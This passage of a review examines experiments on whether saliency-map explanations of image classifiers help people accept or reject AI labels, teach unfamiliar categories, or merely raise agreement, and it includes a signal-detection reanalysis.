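Müller's main explanation for the mixed results is that the studies gave people different kinds of tasks. In 54.4% of the studies the task was about the AI, such as predicting its answer or checking whether it relied on something it should not. In 39.7% the task was about the image, such as naming the bird or deciding whether a tumour was present. The other studies included both.

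Saliency maps helped more often in tasks about the AI, and most consistently when people were looking for a bias. If a network recognises an animal by its background, a map that highlights the background comes close to revealing the fault, because the person mostly needs to know which part of the image the network used.

In all three experiments by Colin and colleagues, participants had to predict the classifier's answer, but the maps did not always help. According to Müller, they helped when the classifier was biased and when it correctly told apart two very similar types of leaf, but not when it kept confusing two similar species of fox. Müller suggests that the maps failed in cases like this because they looked almost identical for right and wrong predictions. Across the three experiments, the maps became less useful as the features that separated the categories became more alike.

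In tasks about the image, Müller found no convincing evidence that the maps help people classify everyday objects, and little sign that they help with hard categories. Doctors usually did no better with maps than without them, and neither did experts looking for mines in sonar images. Most of the exceptions were studies that compared performance with random guessing. Maps did help when they served as feedback while people learned categories, but learning a category is a different task from judging a label.

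The effect of saliency maps also depended on whether the AI was right. In tasks about the AI, maps mostly helped when it was wrong, because they could show that it had relied on strange evidence, whereas in tasks about the image they helped only when it was right. This is discouraging for laypeople classifying birds, who need help most when the AI's label is wrong.

The accept-or-reject task belongs partly to each group, because it asks about the AI's label but people have to study the image to answer. Müller classed the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues as tasks about the image, and HIVE's agreement task and a similar accept-or-reject study as tasks about the AI. He admits that the line between the groups is thin and that this may blur the comparison. The contrast is probably real at the extremes, such as bug-hunting and naming birds, but it is less useful for predicting results on tasks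 in between.

### Sorting birds that look alike

Qi, Khorram and Li (2017), in *Embedding Deep Networks into Visual Explanations*, started from a complaint about ordinary heatmaps: each one explains a single photograph and gives people no general concept to carry over to the next. They attached a small extra network to the classifier. It squeezes thousands of internal values into a handful of numbers, written $E_1, E_2, \dots$, whose weighted sum has to reproduce the classifier's score for the species:

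$$\hat{y} \approx \sum_k v_k E_k$$

Training also pushes the numbers to keep as much relevant detail as possible and to differ from one another. Each number then gets its own heatmap. For a European goldfinch, one map marked the golden feathers, which contributed 63.1 to the score, and another marked the red forehead, which contributed 15.2. For a green-tailed towhee, the green feathers contributed 37.2 and the red crown 28.5. People have to identify these features by looking at the maps, because the method does not name them.

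The 2021 journal version added an experiment in which people sorted images that were hard to tell apart, including photographs of very similar birds. Müller reports that people could not group the images as the AI did when they saw ordinary saliency maps, but could when they saw a separate map for each feature.

This is close to what the where-and-what argument predicts. A single highlighted patch over a bird combines the feathers and the forehead. Separate maps show each one separately, and when the same map highlights a red crown across many pictures, a person can guess that the red crown is what matters.

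The experiment is weaker evidence on whether people can spot wrong labels, because it measured whether they sorted like the AI, which can be wrong. Qi and colleagues were also testing their own method, and Müller cautions that researchers often design such comparisons to highlight a new method's advantages over plain saliency maps.

### Guessing ages with real and false maps

If the content of a map makes no difference, people should do as well with a false map as with a real one. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, tested this with 1,058 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants guessed a person's age from a photograph of their face. Most groups also saw a neural network's guess, and some saw a map as well.

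Chu and colleagues kept the network's guess the same and changed only the map. The real map came from the network that had made the guess, and it mostly marked the areas around the eyes and the lines on the face. The second map came from another network, which they had trained on photographs whose background brightness changed with the person's age, and it often marked the background as well as the face. The third was a random blob near the edge of the picture.

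| What people saw with the face | Average error in years | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0 | 9.4–10.5 |
| The network's guess | 8.4 | 7.8–9.0 |
| The guess and a real map | 8.0 | 7.5–8.5 |
| The guess and the other network's map | 8.5 | 8.0–9.1 |
| The guess and a random map | 8.7 | 8.1–9.2 |

The network's guess clearly helped. The maps ranked in the expected order, but the differences between them were small and none was statistically significant. The real map lowered the average error by only 0.4 years compared with no map. Another group saw the guess attributed to "Pat", an AI teammate pictured as a cartoon robot, and was told that Pat was not perfect. This description gave no information about how the network worked, yet the group's average error was also 8.0 years.

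People did not seem to find the false maps very strange. They rated how clear and reasonable the explanations were on a scale from 1 to 7, giving the real map an average of 5.37, the other network's map 5.05 and the random one 4.71. Some did notice the problem, including one participant who described the maps as "totally out of whack, like on the wall". Others saw that the maps highlighted the wrong areas but went along with the network because its age estimates seemed about right.

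This is the best direct evidence for the view, but it does not show that the maps had no effect. Chu and colleagues planned the experiment to detect a difference of one year, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. The gap between the real and random maps was 0.7 years. For trust, measured as the distance between a person's guess and the network's, the confidence intervals include even larger effects. The real map could have moved people's guesses about one year closer to the network's, and the random map could have moved them almost a year and a half further away.

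Another of their results fits the where-and-what argument well. Maps of individual faces made little difference for groups that never saw the network's guess. Another group began by seeing example maps and a written summary of what the network relied on, including the areas around the eyes and lines anywhere on the face. The summary stayed on screen during the task. This group's guesses were on average 1.2 years more accurate than those of people with no help. Like the maps, the summary gave locations, but it also named something to look for.

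Müller suggests that people guessing ages already know where to look but have trouble turning wrinkles into a number. That seems plausible, but it limits what the experiment can show about birds and dogs. Most people have seen many faces of known age but few labelled pictures of a bird like the grandala, so a map might help them more with birds by showing them where to look. Participants also answered with a number, which they could move slightly towards the network's guess, whereas a label has to be accepted or rejected outright.

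### Whether a map lets people check the label

Fok and Weld (2023) offer a more general reason why explanations so often fail. According to Müller, they argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the AI's answer, and saliency maps do not.

Suppose a program labels a bird "European goldfinch" and explains in writing that the species has a red forehead. A layperson who sees that the bird's forehead is grey has a reason to reject the label. If the program only highlights the forehead, the same person learns that the forehead mattered but not what it should look like, so they can't check the label unless they already know the species.

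In the dog experiment, people looked at three training photographs of the named breed before each question, so a map that marked the ear could have prompted them to compare ears. But accuracy was no better with Grad-CAM than without it. Perhaps the highlighted areas were too spread out to show which part to compare, or perhaps people did not think of using the maps that way. Nguyen and colleagues did not test precise maps together with instructions to compare.

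Müller thinks the review supports Fok and Weld, because people with saliency maps usually did no better than the AI alone. But Fok and Weld's own review covered many kinds of data and explanation and included only two or three studies of image classification, so it could not establish much about heatmaps by itself. Their argument is also compatible with maps helping people decide whether a picture contains a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a suitcase, because a person can check the highlighted spot. Müller notes that correct highlighting has consistently improved performance in research on visual inspection.

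### Better aim, same decisions

Researchers often grade saliency maps without involving people, by checking whether the heat falls on the labelled object. If the "where" mattered to people, maps with better aim should lead to better decisions. Nguyen and colleagues compared three such scores with the accuracy of the people who had used the maps:

- The pointing game checks whether the hottest point lies inside a box that someone has drawn around the object.
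- Intersection over union divides the area that the map and the box share by the total area they cover.
- Weakly supervised localisation draws a box around the heat and passes the map if the two boxes have an intersection over union above 0.5.

The researchers calculated the correlation, $r$, between the score and people's accuracy across 150 correctly labelled photographs from each collection. A value of 1 would mean that accuracy rose in a straight line with the score, and 0 would mean no linear relation. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, $r$ was between 0.15 and 0.22. For Grad-CAM on dogs, and for Extremal Perturbation on both collections, it was between −0.12 and 0.07. Even the highest value, 0.22, means the score accounts for only about 5% of the variation in accuracy between photographs. People often made the right decision even when the map barely overlapped the object.

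Nguyen and colleagues take this as a reason to rethink the scores, and it fits the view that location alone is of little help. But the numbers are weaker evidence than they seem, because only about two people saw each photograph with a given map. With two answers, the accuracy for a photograph can only be 0, 50 or 100%. Measurements that rough pull even a real correlation towards zero.

The comparison also left out wrong labels, because the hand-drawn boxes mark only the true category. It therefore cannot show whether a well-aimed map helps people reject a wrong label.

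### A search for errors without people

Saliency maps might contain warnings of a wrong label that laypeople miss. Chapagai and colleagues used a computer to look for such warnings in maps of chest X-rays. They trained two networks on images from one American hospital, a convolutional network called DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches. They then tested both on images from the same hospital, Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi, for a total of 303,768 decisions per network.

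For each decision they measured how strongly the heat was concentrated on the chest:

$$E = \frac{\text{share of the heat inside the chest region}}{\text{share of the image that the region covers}}$$

If the chest region fills half the picture and contains 80% of the heat, $E$ is 1.6. Heat spread evenly over the picture gives an $E$ of 1.

They next built an error detector from two signs of confidence: how far the network's score was from the threshold for reporting a finding, and how much the score changed when they mirrored the X-ray. They added $E$ to see whether the detector improved. The measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the chance that the detector gives a correct finding a higher score than a wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5. These are the results for findings that DenseNet-121 reported, with Grad-CAM maps:

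| Test site | AUC, distance from threshold alone | AUC, $E$ alone | Change from adding $E$ to the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 0.646 | 0.484 | +0.002 |
| Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | −0.009 |
| Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 | −0.023 |

The transformer did no better, with changes between 0.000 and +0.005. Allowing for statistical uncertainty, Chapagai and colleagues rule out a gain of more than 0.011 for either network at any site, if the detector is calibrated at the training hospital. Maps for wrong findings also usually highlighted the chest, just as the map for a wrong breed label usually highlights the dog.

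$E$ carried some information in Hanoi, but adding it still made the detector worse. At the training hospital, maps with more heat on the chest were associated with slightly more errors after accounting for confidence, so the detector learned to treat such heat as evidence against a finding. In Hanoi, the association was reversed. Chapagai and colleagues think much of the reversal came from a different mix of findings at the two sites.

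Recalibrating the detector with local labels helped it spot findings the network had missed, but not false findings. At Stanford, the AUC for missed findings rose by 0.030 for DenseNet-121 and 0.052 for the transformer, and in Hanoi it rose by 0.024 for DenseNet-121. So the maps held some information beyond the network's confidence, though extracting it took labelled cases from each hospital.

Chapagai and colleagues tested only one summary of a map, $E$, and it is crude. It separates heat on the chest from heat elsewhere, much as the pointing game separates heat on the bird from heat on the branch, but it ignores which part of the chest is marked. A radiologist who knows what a collapsed lung looks like might get more from the same map, but the study did not test any human readers.

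## The view that saliency maps can help people with unfamiliar categories

On this view, saliency maps can help laypeople learn to recognize unfamiliar categories, even though the maps show only where to look. Field guides to birds and butterflies help in a similar way, by naming a species and marking the features that identify it. The maps can help only if the task gives people something to learn from them or to check with them.

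Researchers have used saliency maps to teach people to recognize species, to help them predict a classifier's answers, and to advise them on which mushrooms to pick, with the clearest gains coming from teaching.

### Teaching with maps of the correct category

In *Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations* (2018), Mac Aodha, Su and colleagues recruited learners on Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught each learner one of three sets of categories. The first set was five butterfly species. Monarchs and viceroys look very similar, queens are hard to tell from them from underneath, and the other two species are distinctive. The second was retinal scans that were either normal or showed one of two conditions. The third was three handwritten Chinese characters.

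Learners saw 20 pictures, one at a time, and chose a category for each before they found out the right answer. Some groups got only the correct name. Others also got a saliency map, which alternated with the picture every half second. Everyone then classified 20 new pictures without feedback or maps. Each group had about 40 learners.

The maps came from a network trained on the same categories and were built much like the full map $M^c$ that Grad-CAM starts from. However, Mac Aodha and colleagues always used the weights of the true category, regardless of the network's prediction. Their maps were also finer, with a 16 by 16 grid in which each cell covered about 0.4% of the picture, compared with 2% in ResNet-34's last layer. In their examples, the map marked the band on a viceroy's wing and the white spots on a queen's, both of which naturalists use to identify the species.

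These are the average scores on the new pictures. Guessing would give 20% for butterflies and 33% for the other two sets.

| Teaching pictures | Feedback | Butterflies | Retinas | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | name | 65.20% | 51.05% | 47.05% |
| Random | name and map | 67.31% | 62.58% | 58.90% |
| Chosen by an older algorithm | name | 65.00% | 64.63% | 51.91% |
| Chosen by the new algorithm | name and map | 68.33% | 72.38% | 46.35% |

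The first two rows give the fairest comparison because both used random pictures. Maps raised scores by about 12 points for retinas and characters but by only 2 points for butterflies. With 40 learners per group and 20 test pictures each, the difference between two groups has a standard error of at least 2.4 points from chance alone. So the butterfly gain could easily be due to chance, but the other two gains are probably real.

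This fits the view poorly, because butterflies are the closest of the three sets to birds and dogs. Many learners still confused the three similar species at the end, and Mac Aodha and colleagues suggest that longer lessons might be necessary. The retina scans were probably the least familiar pictures, but they were all aligned and had no distracting backgrounds, so the maps could show the signs of disease clearly.

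The last two rows differ in the pictures as well as the maps. The new algorithm preferred typical pictures with simple maps, and it measured how hard a map was to read by its entropy:

$$\mathrm{diff}(e) = -\frac{1}{J}\sum_j e_j \log e_j$$

Here $e_j$ is the heat at pixel $j$, scaled from 0 to 1, and $J$ is the number of pixels. The result is zero if every pixel has a heat of 0 or 1, and it rises as more pixels fall in between.

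With Chinese characters, the algorithm backfired. Its fourth picture showed the same character as the third but looked very different, and most learners got it wrong. Mac Aodha and colleagues think this early surprise may have misled people for the rest of the lesson. They then replaced the network's measure of similarity with one based on how people had grouped the characters, and scored the clarity of the maps by hand. The maps themselves were probably not the problem, since learners taught this way scored 65.44%, compared with 53.06% for learners who got only names and saw pictures that the older algorithm had chosen using the same groupings.

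### Two warblers

*A Generalized Explanation Framework for Visualization of Deep Learning Model Predictions* (Wang and Vasconcelos, 2023) tested learners on a harder pair of birds, the hooded warbler and the Kentucky warbler. Each species varies a lot, and colour alone does not separate the two. When learners first tried to name 20 of these birds, every learner answered "Don't know".

Learners then studied ten pairs of bird photographs, darkened except for the distinguishing regions. To find these regions, Wang and Vasconcelos combined the maps for the two species with a map of the network's confidence, and kept the areas that counted strongly for one species but little for the other. Finally, the learners answered 20 two-choice questions without visual aids.

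| What was lit during the lesson | Score afterwards |
|---|---|
| Regions that distinguish the two species | 95% |
| The whole photograph | 77% |
| Random regions | 60% |

The 35-point gap between learners shown the distinguishing regions and those shown random ones exaggerates the benefit. Random regions can leave the important parts of the bird darkened, so that group may have had a worse lesson than people with no highlighting. The fully lit photographs make a better comparison, and the gain over them is still large, at 18 points. But Wang and Vasconcelos do not say how many learners took part, which makes it hard to know how much to trust the result.

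We can also learn little about ordinary saliency maps from the experiment, because its maps contrasted two species across two photographs. Wang and Vasconcelos themselves consider Grad-CAM maps very uninformative for such birds.

### Why a lesson differs from advice

In both experiments, the label was known to be right. A learner who saw the name "viceroy" and a map highlighting the wing could trust the name, use the map to find the band in the photograph, and remember that viceroys have one. After a few examples, the learner could look for the band without a map.

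In an accept-or-reject task, the label itself is in doubt. Suppose a network labels a monarch a viceroy and the map marks the same part of the wing. Someone who knows that viceroys have a band there will notice that it is missing and reject the label, but a beginner won't know that anything is missing and may even conclude that viceroys have no band. This could happen even if the map accurately showed what the network used.

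Designers cannot solve this by using the teaching maps for advice, because someone has to know the true category to make its map, and then nobody needs the AI's label. Showing people several maps without saying which one is right does not solve it either. When the network was wrong in HIVE's distinction task, people identified the true species' map about as often as they would have by guessing.

### One test with three outcomes

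Colin and colleagues, whose argument about "where" and "what" Müller adopts, had participants learn from the classifier's answers. Participants studied five pictures with those answers, then predicted the classifier's answers for seven new pictures, and repeated this process until they had done it three times. They saw maps only with the pictures they studied, and they never learned the true categories.

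Each of the three experiments had about 240 participants, divided into eight groups. One group saw no maps. Another saw maps that highlighted whatever stood out in the picture, without using any information from the classifier. The other six groups each saw maps from a different saliency method.

The categories and classifiers were chosen to represent three different uses of explanations:

- For huskies and wolves, the classifier relied on the background, such as snow or grass, and half of the answers people saw were wrong.
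- For leaves from two plant families, people could not rely on the outline and had to notice details such as the veins or the edge.
- For kit foxes and red foxes from ImageNet, the classifier often confused the two species, and half of its answers were again wrong.

The table shows how often people predicted the classifier's answer correctly, averaged here over the three tests. Guessing would give 50%.

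| Maps during study | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Classifier-blind | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |
| Occlusion | 74.9% | 82.6% | 55.4% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 71.1% | 83.4% | 58.7% |
| Gradient × input | 65.7% | 79.6% | 56.7% |
| Plain gradient | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |

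With huskies and wolves, Grad-CAM, Occlusion and SmoothGrad were significantly better than no map. It makes sense that Grad-CAM did best, because a coarse heatmap is enough to show that the classifier is using the snow.

With leaves, the significant gains came from the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. All three give a value to each pixel, so they can mark a vein or a serrated edge. Grad-CAM's gain of 7 points was not significant. With foxes, no method helped. People who had studied Grad-CAM maps scored 6 points lower than people who had studied no maps, though the differences between the groups were not significant overall.

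The leaf experiment is the best evidence that saliency maps help with unfamiliar categories. Colin and colleagues chose two families that laypeople were unlikely to tell apart unaided, and the best maps raised scores by about 10 points. The classifier-blind map raised them by less than 2 points, so the benefit probably did not come from having something colourful to look at.

Colin and colleagues explain the fox result by arguing that the marked regions looked too similar, and their computed measure of visual similarity was high for every method. They may be right, but three sets of pictures are too few to settle it. The kind of mistake may also matter. The husky classifier's mistakes followed a simple rule, because it used the background, but nobody identified a similar rule behind the mistakes on foxes. If there was no visible rule, people could not have learned one from the maps.

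Predicting a classifier's answer is also different from judging whether it is right. Someone who has worked out that snow leads to "wolf" can predict that the classifier will call a husky in the snow a wolf, but has to recognise the husky to know that the label is wrong. A person who has learned the classifier's rule for leaves will tend to repeat its mistakes.

Maps have also helped slightly with familiar animals. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked 64 people whether a network would detect the cat or horse in a new photograph. People who had seen maps for similar photographs were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for people who had not (p = 0.045). Alqaraawi and colleagues describe the help as very limited.

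### The 2025 comparison of three methods

In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) compared Grad-CAM with LIME, which highlights whole segments of a picture, and Guided Backpropagation, which mostly highlights edges. They report that Grad-CAM most improved people's ability to estimate how often a classifier is right and to predict which pictures it will label correctly.

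In each round, participants saw three ImageNet photographs from one category, with saliency maps from a ResNet-50 network. They estimated what percentage of that category the network labels correctly. They then predicted which of six more photographs from the category the network would get right.

| Maps | Average error in the estimate | Wrong predictions about the six photographs |
|---|---|---|
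| Grad-CAM | 18.1 points | 37% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 20.3 points | 39% |
| LIME | 21.3 points | 40% |

Grad-CAM was significantly better than both other methods on the estimates, but significantly better than only LIME on the six photographs. The groups did not differ significantly in how much they trusted the classifier or the maps.

Every participant saw maps of some kind, so the experiment can rank the methods but cannot show that any of them was better than no map. There is some reason to doubt that any was, because ResNet-50 labels roughly three quarters of ImageNet's validation photographs correctly. If the six photographs were typical, a person who predicted that the network would label all of them correctly would have been wrong only about 25% of the time, less often than any of the groups.

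The 166 participants were also graduates in information or communication technology, and about half had some experience with saliency maps. They were not laypeople in the sense used here, and people with less technical training might have found the maps harder to use.

### Advice about mushrooms

A group at Johannes Kepler University Linz tested the view in a setting much closer to real use. They designed a mock phone app, Forestly, that showed predictions from a ResNet-50 network trained on mushroom images. For each photograph, the app gave a ranked list of likely species with percentages, showed whether each was edible and added an overall edibility score. All the mushrooms had look-alikes, and some of the predictions were wrong.

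Leichtmann, Humer and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on trust and human behavior*, compared people who saw only an AI's advice on mushrooms with people who also saw explanations. The 410 participants judged whether each mushroom was edible and whether they would pick it for a stew. Those who saw explanations made significantly more correct decisions. A short lesson on how the AI worked made no significant difference, and neither did people's knowledge of mushrooms or AI.

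The explanations combined Grad-CAM maps with nearest neighbours, so this experiment cannot show whether the maps contributed anything. The group repeated it at an arts festival, where 328 visitors searched an artificial forest for model mushrooms and scanned them with a tablet. People with explanations again made better decisions. But in the group's account, *Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust*, most visitors seemed to struggle with Grad-CAM, and most of those given explanations said they looked mainly at the nearest neighbours.

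In *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking* (2022), Humer, Hinterreiter and colleagues tested the explanations separately with 501 people. One group saw no explanation, one saw Grad-CAM maps, one saw nearest neighbours, and one saw a new kind of map that linked the marked areas to concepts related to mushrooms. Nearest neighbours improved decisions the most. Humer and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM might not help users as much as expected.

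Before the experiment, the researchers sorted the explanations into reassuring ones, which seemed to fit the prediction, and concerning ones, which suggested that something was wrong. A Grad-CAM map that marked only the background would be concerning. Explanations seemed to work best when they were reassuring about right predictions and concerning about wrong ones. The abstract reports this for every method tested, while *Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust* mentions only nearest neighbours and the new maps.

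For two mushrooms with a wrong prediction and concerning nearest neighbours, people who saw those neighbours chose correctly much more often. This is encouraging, but it comes from only two photographs, and nearest neighbours are not saliency maps.

Grad-CAM may rarely be able to give such a warning. A rough estimate from HIVE's figures for birds is that, in 1,000 photographs, the hottest point of the map would miss the bird for about 65 correct labels and 32 wrong ones. A person who rejected the label in all of these cases would be wrong about two times out of three, and would still overlook most of the network's errors.

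### Which results concern a doubtful label

For the accept-or-reject task, what matters is whether people had to judge an answer that might be wrong.

| Experiment | What people decided | Did they judge a doubtful answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Mac Aodha and colleagues | which category a new picture showed | no |
| Wang and Vasconcelos | which of two warblers it was | no |
| Colin and colleagues | what the classifier would answer | no |
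| Kares and colleagues | how often, and on which pictures, the classifier would be right | only in part, since they knew the true category |
| The Linz group | whether a mushroom was edible and whether to pick it | yes |

Some studies have also found that maps help people foresee errors on adversarial images, but that is again a prediction about the classifier.

Even the mushroom task differs a little from judging a label, because an app that mistakes one poisonous species for another is still right to advise leaving the mushroom alone. But people did have to decide whether to follow advice that could be wrong. When the Linz group tested the explanations separately, example photographs, not Grad-CAM, gave the best results.

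The lessons in the teaching experiments could indirectly help people spot wrong labels. If an AI's label can only be one of two warblers, naming the bird and judging the label are the same task, so a learner who names 95% of the birds correctly could reject about 95% of the wrong labels without seeing a map. Neither teaching experiment tested this, and covering many species would take many lessons. The 200 species in CUB form 19,900 pairs, although only the pairs that look alike would need a lesson. Learners would also have to trust what they had learned when a confident classifier disagreed with them.

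## Whether people judge worse or only agree more often

A saliency map can lower people's accuracy by making right and wrong labels harder to tell apart, or by making people accept more labels of both kinds. A warning that the AI is often wrong might help someone who agrees too readily, but it would do little for someone who can't tell right labels from wrong ones, because they would start rejecting right labels too.

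An accuracy score does not show whether people judge labels worse or only agree with the AI more often. Suppose two people each judge 100 labels, half of them right. The first accepts 40 of the 50 right labels and 30 of the 50 wrong ones. The second accepts only 20 of the right labels and 10 of the wrong ones. Both make 60 correct decisions and are equally good at telling right labels from wrong ones, but the first tends to accept labels and the second tends to reject them. If the AI were right nine times in ten, the first person would score 76% and the second 44%.

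### Sensitivity and bias

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in experimental psychology, measures each effect separately. It assumes that every label feels right to some degree. Correct labels feel more right on average, but the feeling varies between photographs, so some wrong labels feel more right than some correct ones. A person accepts a label when this feeling passes their personal threshold.

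Sensitivity, written $d'$ ("d prime"), is the distance between the average feeling for right labels and the average for wrong ones, in standard deviations. Response bias, written $c$, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. Let $a$ be the share of right labels that people accept, as before, and $f$ the share of wrong labels that they accept, which equals $1-r$. Then

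$$d' = z(a) - z(f), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(a) + z(f)\,]$$

The function $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. A $d'$ of 0 means people accept right and wrong labels equally often. With no bias and equal numbers of right and wrong labels, a $d'$ of 1 gives 69% accuracy and a $d'$ of 2 gives 84%. A negative $c$ means a person is biased towards accepting labels.

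### The dog photographs, split by right and wrong labels

Nguyen and colleagues report how often each group correctly judged right and wrong labels on the unaltered dog photographs, half of which had right labels. The last two columns below are new calculations from those pooled rates and were not tested for significance.

| Shown with the label and score | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted | $d'$ | $c$ |
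|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 75.14% | 58.29% | 0.47 | −0.44 |
| Grad-CAM | 77.85% | 60.53% | 0.50 | −0.52 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 79.03% | 67.52% | 0.35 | −0.63 |
| Classifier-blind map | 71.17% | 53.82% | 0.46 | −0.33 |

For people who saw no map, for example, $z(75.14\%)$ is 0.68 and $z(58.29\%)$ is 0.21. The difference is 0.47, and minus half the sum is −0.44.

Sensitivity was low in every group. The same calculation for the unaltered ImageNet photographs gives values between 1.25 and 1.47, roughly three times as high. Every dog group also tended to answer yes, including the people who saw no map.

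Grad-CAM hardly changed sensitivity or bias, but Extremal Perturbation seems to have changed both. People with Extremal Perturbation maps accepted 9.2 percentage points more of the wrong labels than people without a map. If sensitivity had stayed at 0.47 and only the bias had moved to −0.63, people would have accepted about 81% of right labels and 65% of wrong ones. So about 7 of the 9.2 points come from a greater tendency to agree, and about 2 come from poorer judgment.

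The evidence is also firmer for the shift in bias than for the drop in sensitivity. Each group gave 600 to 700 answers about unaltered dogs. If every answer were independent, the drop in $d'$ of 0.12 would have a standard error of about 0.15, so it could easily be chance. The shift in $c$ of 0.19 would have a standard error of about 0.07. The true standard errors are larger, because each person gave about 20 of these answers and some people say yes more often than others. Pooling people with different thresholds also tends to make $d'$ look a little lower than it is for a typical person. Still, Extremal Perturbation seems to have made people agree more often, though it is unclear whether it also made them judge worse.

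Nguyen and colleagues also noticed that people agreed with the AI more often when they saw a saliency map. Counting right and wrong labels together, people accepted 66.67% of labels with no map, 69.10% with Grad-CAM and 73.27% with Extremal Perturbation. They note that this matches earlier findings on text, where explanations made people agree with an AI more often whether or not it was right.

The classifier-blind map was the exception, with people accepting 62.66% of the labels. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that people rejected more labels because these maps had nothing to do with the prediction or looked poor. The group's $d'$ was almost the same as with no map, so people seem to have become more cautious without becoming better judges. The four-point difference could be chance, but it is a reason not to treat the classifier-blind map as completely neutral. If it makes people more cautious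 and a real map makes them more likely to agree, comparing the two overstates how much the real map raises agreement.

HIVE's results for Grad-CAM on birds, converted in the same way, give a bias $c$ of −0.52, the same as for Grad-CAM on dogs, and a sensitivity $d'$ of only 0.15. Sensitivity was low partly because the species names were hidden. There was no control group, so the bias cannot be attributed to the maps.

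### When extra agreement pays

Agreeing more often led to more mistakes in the dog experiment because two thirds of the labels, including those for the adversarial images, were wrong. Laypeople who expected a robot "trained to recognize" objects to be right most of the time would have accepted its labels too readily in this test, although the same readiness would have been sensible for the full collection of dog photographs.

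Signal detection theory can also find the threshold that gives the highest accuracy. For someone with a $d'$ as low as 0.47, knowing how often the AI is right improves accuracy far more than studying the photograph does. If the AI is right 77% of the time, the best threshold accepts nearly every label and scores 77.0%, no higher than accepting every label without looking. If the AI is right a third of the time, the best threshold rejects nearly every label and scores 67.3%, compared with 66.7% for rejecting all of them.

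For any map, there is a break-even point at which the extra right labels that people accept exactly make up for the extra wrong ones. If the map raises the two acceptance rates by $\Delta a$ and $\Delta f$, accuracy stays the same when $p\,\Delta a = (1-p)\,\Delta f$, so the break-even share of right labels is

$$p^* = \frac{\Delta f}{\Delta a + \Delta f}$$

For Extremal Perturbation, $\Delta a$ is 3.89 points and $\Delta f$ is 9.23, so $p^*$ is about 70%. If people's acceptance rates stayed the same whatever the mix, their scores would be as follows:

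| AI right on | No map | Extremal Perturbation | Accepting every label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 58.4% | 55.8% | 50% |
| 70% | 65.1% | 65.1% | 70% |
| 77% | 67.5% | 68.3% | 77% |
| 90% | 71.8% | 74.4% | 90% |

For Grad-CAM, the break-even point is about 45%, but this estimate is based on changes of less than three percentage points in each rate, which may just be noise.

The 70% is a rough figure that depends on the photographs as well as on the share of right labels. The experiment used equal numbers of easy, medium and hard photographs, but in the full collection most right labels are on easy ones. Extremal Perturbation made little difference to those labels, as people accepted 86.67% of them without a map and 87.63% with one. With the map, people still accepted at least 8 percentage points more of the wrong labels at every difficulty level.

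Weighting the bins as in the full collection raises the break-even point to about 85%, assuming that half the medium and half the hard photographs had correct labels. On the same assumption, ResNet-34 was right on about 84% of the photographs in the bins, so the map would have made almost no difference. These figures are also rough, because each rate within a bin comes from only about 100 answers. But they suggest that the five-point drop in the headline result would mostly disappear in ordinary use of the same classifier, without becoming a clear gain.

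The bird classifier in HIVE was right on 81% of its test pictures, between the two estimates. A classifier that was right on 95% would be well above both, so agreeing more often would raise team accuracy. At the experiment's rates, people would score 73.5% without a map and 76.7% with Extremal Perturbation. This is a weak argument for the map, because people would score 95% by accepting every label. As a classifier gets more accurate, there is less reason to ask a layperson about every label, and the person's value depends more on catching the few wrong ones. People who agree more often catch fewer of them, however accurate the classifier is.

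A better classifier might also change the acceptance rates, because its remaining errors would probably be mostly confusions between the closest look-alikes, which laypeople find hardest to reject.

### Wrong labels with high confidence scores

Human review is most needed for the classifier's confident errors, because a threshold rule lets them through. The hard bin contains these errors, along with correct labels that have low scores.

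| Shown with the label and score | Right labels with low scores, accepted | Wrong labels with high scores, rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 64.41% | 25.86% |
| Grad-CAM | 59.41% | 19.59% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 70.64% | 15.24% |
| Classifier-blind map | 59.43% | 28.04% |

People caught about one in four confident errors with no map and fewer than one in six with Extremal Perturbation. In every group, they accepted confident wrong labels more often than hesitant right ones, so $d'$ in this bin is negative, from −0.28 with no map to −0.62 with Grad-CAM. People were following the confidence score, which in this bin is high for wrong labels and low for right ones.

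This design also explains part of the low sensitivity in the pooled figures. Across all three bins, the score carried almost no information about whether the label was right. In the easy bin alone, the group that saw no map had a $d'$ of 1.55. The full collection is much closer to the easy bin, since hard photographs make up only 5.7% of the dogs in the bins.

The Extremal Perturbation map seems to have raised agreement with wrong labels by a similar amount whatever the score. People who saw this map accepted 8 points more of the wrong labels in the easy bin than people who saw no map, and 11 points more in each of the other two bins.

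The best evidence of better judgment, though weak, comes from the medium bin, where the score gives little guidance. There, people with Grad-CAM accepted 84% of the right labels and 65% of the wrong ones, compared with 74% and 67% for people with no map. This gives a $d'$ of 0.60 with Grad-CAM and 0.20 without it. But each rate is based on about 100 answers, so the difference in $d'$ is only about one and a half standard errors, and it is one of many possible comparisons between groups and bins.

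### Agreement with unsure predictions

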